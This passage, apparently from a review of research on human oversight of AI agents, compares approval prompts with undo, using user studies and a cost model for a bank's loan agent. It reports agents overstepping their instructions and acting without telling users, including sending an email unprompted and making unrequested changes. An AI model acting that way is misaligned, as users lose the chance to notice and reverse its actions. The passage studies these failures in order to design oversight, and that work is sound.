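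People tended to rate the kinds of failure they thought hardest to notice as the most serious. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. Bypassing a security control and taking a consequential action without asking were both rated serious and hard to notice.

These are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody had to catch a failure as it happened. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. This may be because experience teaches people what to look for, or because people can only report the failures they noticed.

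One participant described recovering successfully after an agent made changes beyond what they had asked for. The participant compared the old and new files, discarded all the agent's changes and made the fix by hand. They rated the failure as only slightly serious. The undo took a single command, but recovery also required checking the files and redoing the work.

An agent can make mistakes easier to notice by reporting what it did and what it was unsure about, but some agents act without reporting this when an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes tests in which agents had incomplete or ambiguous information about the records they were asked to act on. When the researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one, four of 13 agents went ahead more often in one type of task, by 21 to 44 percentage points, and three did so in another,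 by 29 to 38 points. In a third type, 12 agents went ahead at least sometimes, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of the runs in which they did.

An agent can reasonably take more risks with actions that people can reverse. But if it doesn't tell the user about a risk it took, the user has no particular reason to check, and the option to undo may expire before they use it.

### Whether people use undo, and whether it reassures them too much

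In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested TaskVM, an interface that makes undo prominent. It marks each of the agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it can restore and which effects will remain.

Thirty-seven people used TaskVM for some tasks and an ordinary chat interface for others. In both, they watched a recorded agent run that followed prepared paths when they intervened. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, 17 times in total, compared with two people and four rollbacks with the chat interface. Thirteen of the 17 TaskVM rollbacks were in tasks that did not ask for one. Some people will evidently use undo when the screen offers it clearly, although more than two-thirds of the participants never used it with TaskVM.

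TaskVM also made people feel more in control. They rated their ability to influence, stop and correct the agent at 5.56 out of 7, compared with 4.63 for the chat interface, and their trust at 5.54 compared with 4.36. But they were no better at stepping in. They succeeded in 51.4% of cases with each interface, based on the results at the end of each trial.

The equal success rates for TaskVM and the chat interface are less informative than they look. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat interface, one with neither and nobody with both. If success depended on a person's skill, some people should have succeeded with both. This split suggests that task assignment or scoring largely determined who succeeded.

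Higher trust without better results would be worrying if undo caused it, because people who think they can reverse a mistake may check less carefully before accepting an action. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of undo, because TaskVM also displayed the agent's goals, the facts it had to leave alone and the current state of each application, any of which could have raised trust.

Prakash and Knister suggest that undo encourages people to experiment, and Kulesza and colleagues made the same argument for their email sorter. But none of the studies described here compared an interface that had undo with the same interface without it, so it is unknown whether undo makes reviewers accept more wrong recommendations. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in an agent's work, giving a random half of the participants an undo button, and counting how many errors each half accepted,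 noticed later and reversed in time.

### When people want to be asked first

Some people would rather an agent ask them before acting, even when it does the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview.

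| Task | Success, out of 5 | Trust, out of 5 | Wanted the agent to ask first, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. One acknowledged telling it to send the email, but still expected it to stop for a review first. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that people regret an action the agent took on their behalf, even a competent one, because they would not have authorised it.

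The study by Pochampally and colleagues is consistent with people wanting approval prompts for irreversible actions and being happy with undo for the rest, but they caution that they did not vary reversibility separately from whether other people would see the result. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may have been about quality. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it.

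The schedule task suggests that reversibility alone doesn't prevent regret. The agent saved the schedule as a new file without mentioning it, which surprised eight of the 20 students. Anyone could have deleted the file in a second. One student complained about not being told, which a short notice would have fixed. Under Waghmare and Sufi's policy for restorable actions, the agent acts and then tells the person.

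### Asking first or allowing undo

A designer who has to choose between an approval prompt and undo can compare their expected costs. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is harmful and L the loss if it is. A prompt costs c in the person's time, and the person refuses a share d of the harmful actions. The average cost per action is then:

cost of asking = c + p(1 − d)L

If the agent acts at once, somebody may notice the harm and restore the earlier state. Let s be the chance of that and r the cost of the repair:

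cost of acting = p[s·r + (1 − s)L]

Acting is cheaper when the second cost is lower than the first. As long as a repair costs less than the loss, that condition rearranges to:

s > (d·L − c/p) / (L − r)

Suppose a harmful action costs the bank $1,000, a repair costs $50, and d is 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's study of approval prompts. If prompts cost nothing, the threshold is 136 / 950, or about 0.14, so acting and allowing undo is cheaper than prompting when people notice and reverse more than about one harmful action in seven. Any prompt cost lowers the threshold, which falls to 0.09 if each prompt costs 50 cents and one action in 100 is harmful.

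If nobody can reverse the action, s is zero, and acting without a prompt is cheaper only when p·d·L is less than c. If one action in 100 is harmful, p·d·L is $1.36, so a 50-cent prompt is worth its cost. If one in 1,000 is harmful, p·d·L is 14 cents, or about eight seconds of the officer's time at a dollar a minute.

These numbers are an illustration. The result depends heavily on d, and a prompt that people read carefully is much harder to beat. The following thresholds for s assume that prompts cost nothing:

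| Share of harmful actions refused (d) | Repair costs $50 | Repair costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.136 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | Undo never wins |

Averages can also make undo look cheaper than asking when it isn't. Suppose half of the harmful actions cost $100 each and people reverse 80% of them, while the other half cost $1,900 each and people reverse only 5%. The average loss is $1,000 and the average s is 0.425, well above the threshold of 0.14. Based on those averages, undo would cost $596 per harmful action and asking would cost $864. But calculating the two kinds separately puts the cost of undo at $934, more than asking, because people rarely reverse the expensive mistakes. If Mittal and colleagues' participants are right that serious failures are harder to notice, a bank should estimate s separately for each type of action.

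The bank can also ask first and still allow undo afterwards. With one harmful action in 100, a 50-cent prompt, a $50 repair and an s of 0.5, the average costs per action are:

asking, no undo: $0.50 + 0.01 × 0.864 × $1,000 = $9.14

acting, with undo: 0.01 × (0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $1,000) = $5.25

asking, with undo: $0.50 + 0.01 × 0.864 × $525 = $5.04

Using both a prompt and undo is slightly cheaper than using undo alone, provided that officers read the prompts as carefully as before. If having undo relaxed them so much that they refused only 5% of harmful actions instead of 13.6%, the cost of using both would rise to $5.49 and the prompt would no longer be worth having. No experiment has measured how undo affects the care officers take with prompts.

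The formulas also leave out the loss from refusing safe actions, so they understate the downside of asking. They omit any harm that occurs before a repair too, unless r includes it. The loan agent can probably change the income field without asking first, since the officer will see the new figure again when she checks the score, but it should probably ask before paying out the loan.

The bank can make the acceptance letter reversible by delaying it. If the agent places the letter in an outbox that sends it an hour later, the officer can cancel it during that hour. This is management by exception with a deadline, and s is the chance that she opens the outbox and spots the wrong letter before the hour is up.
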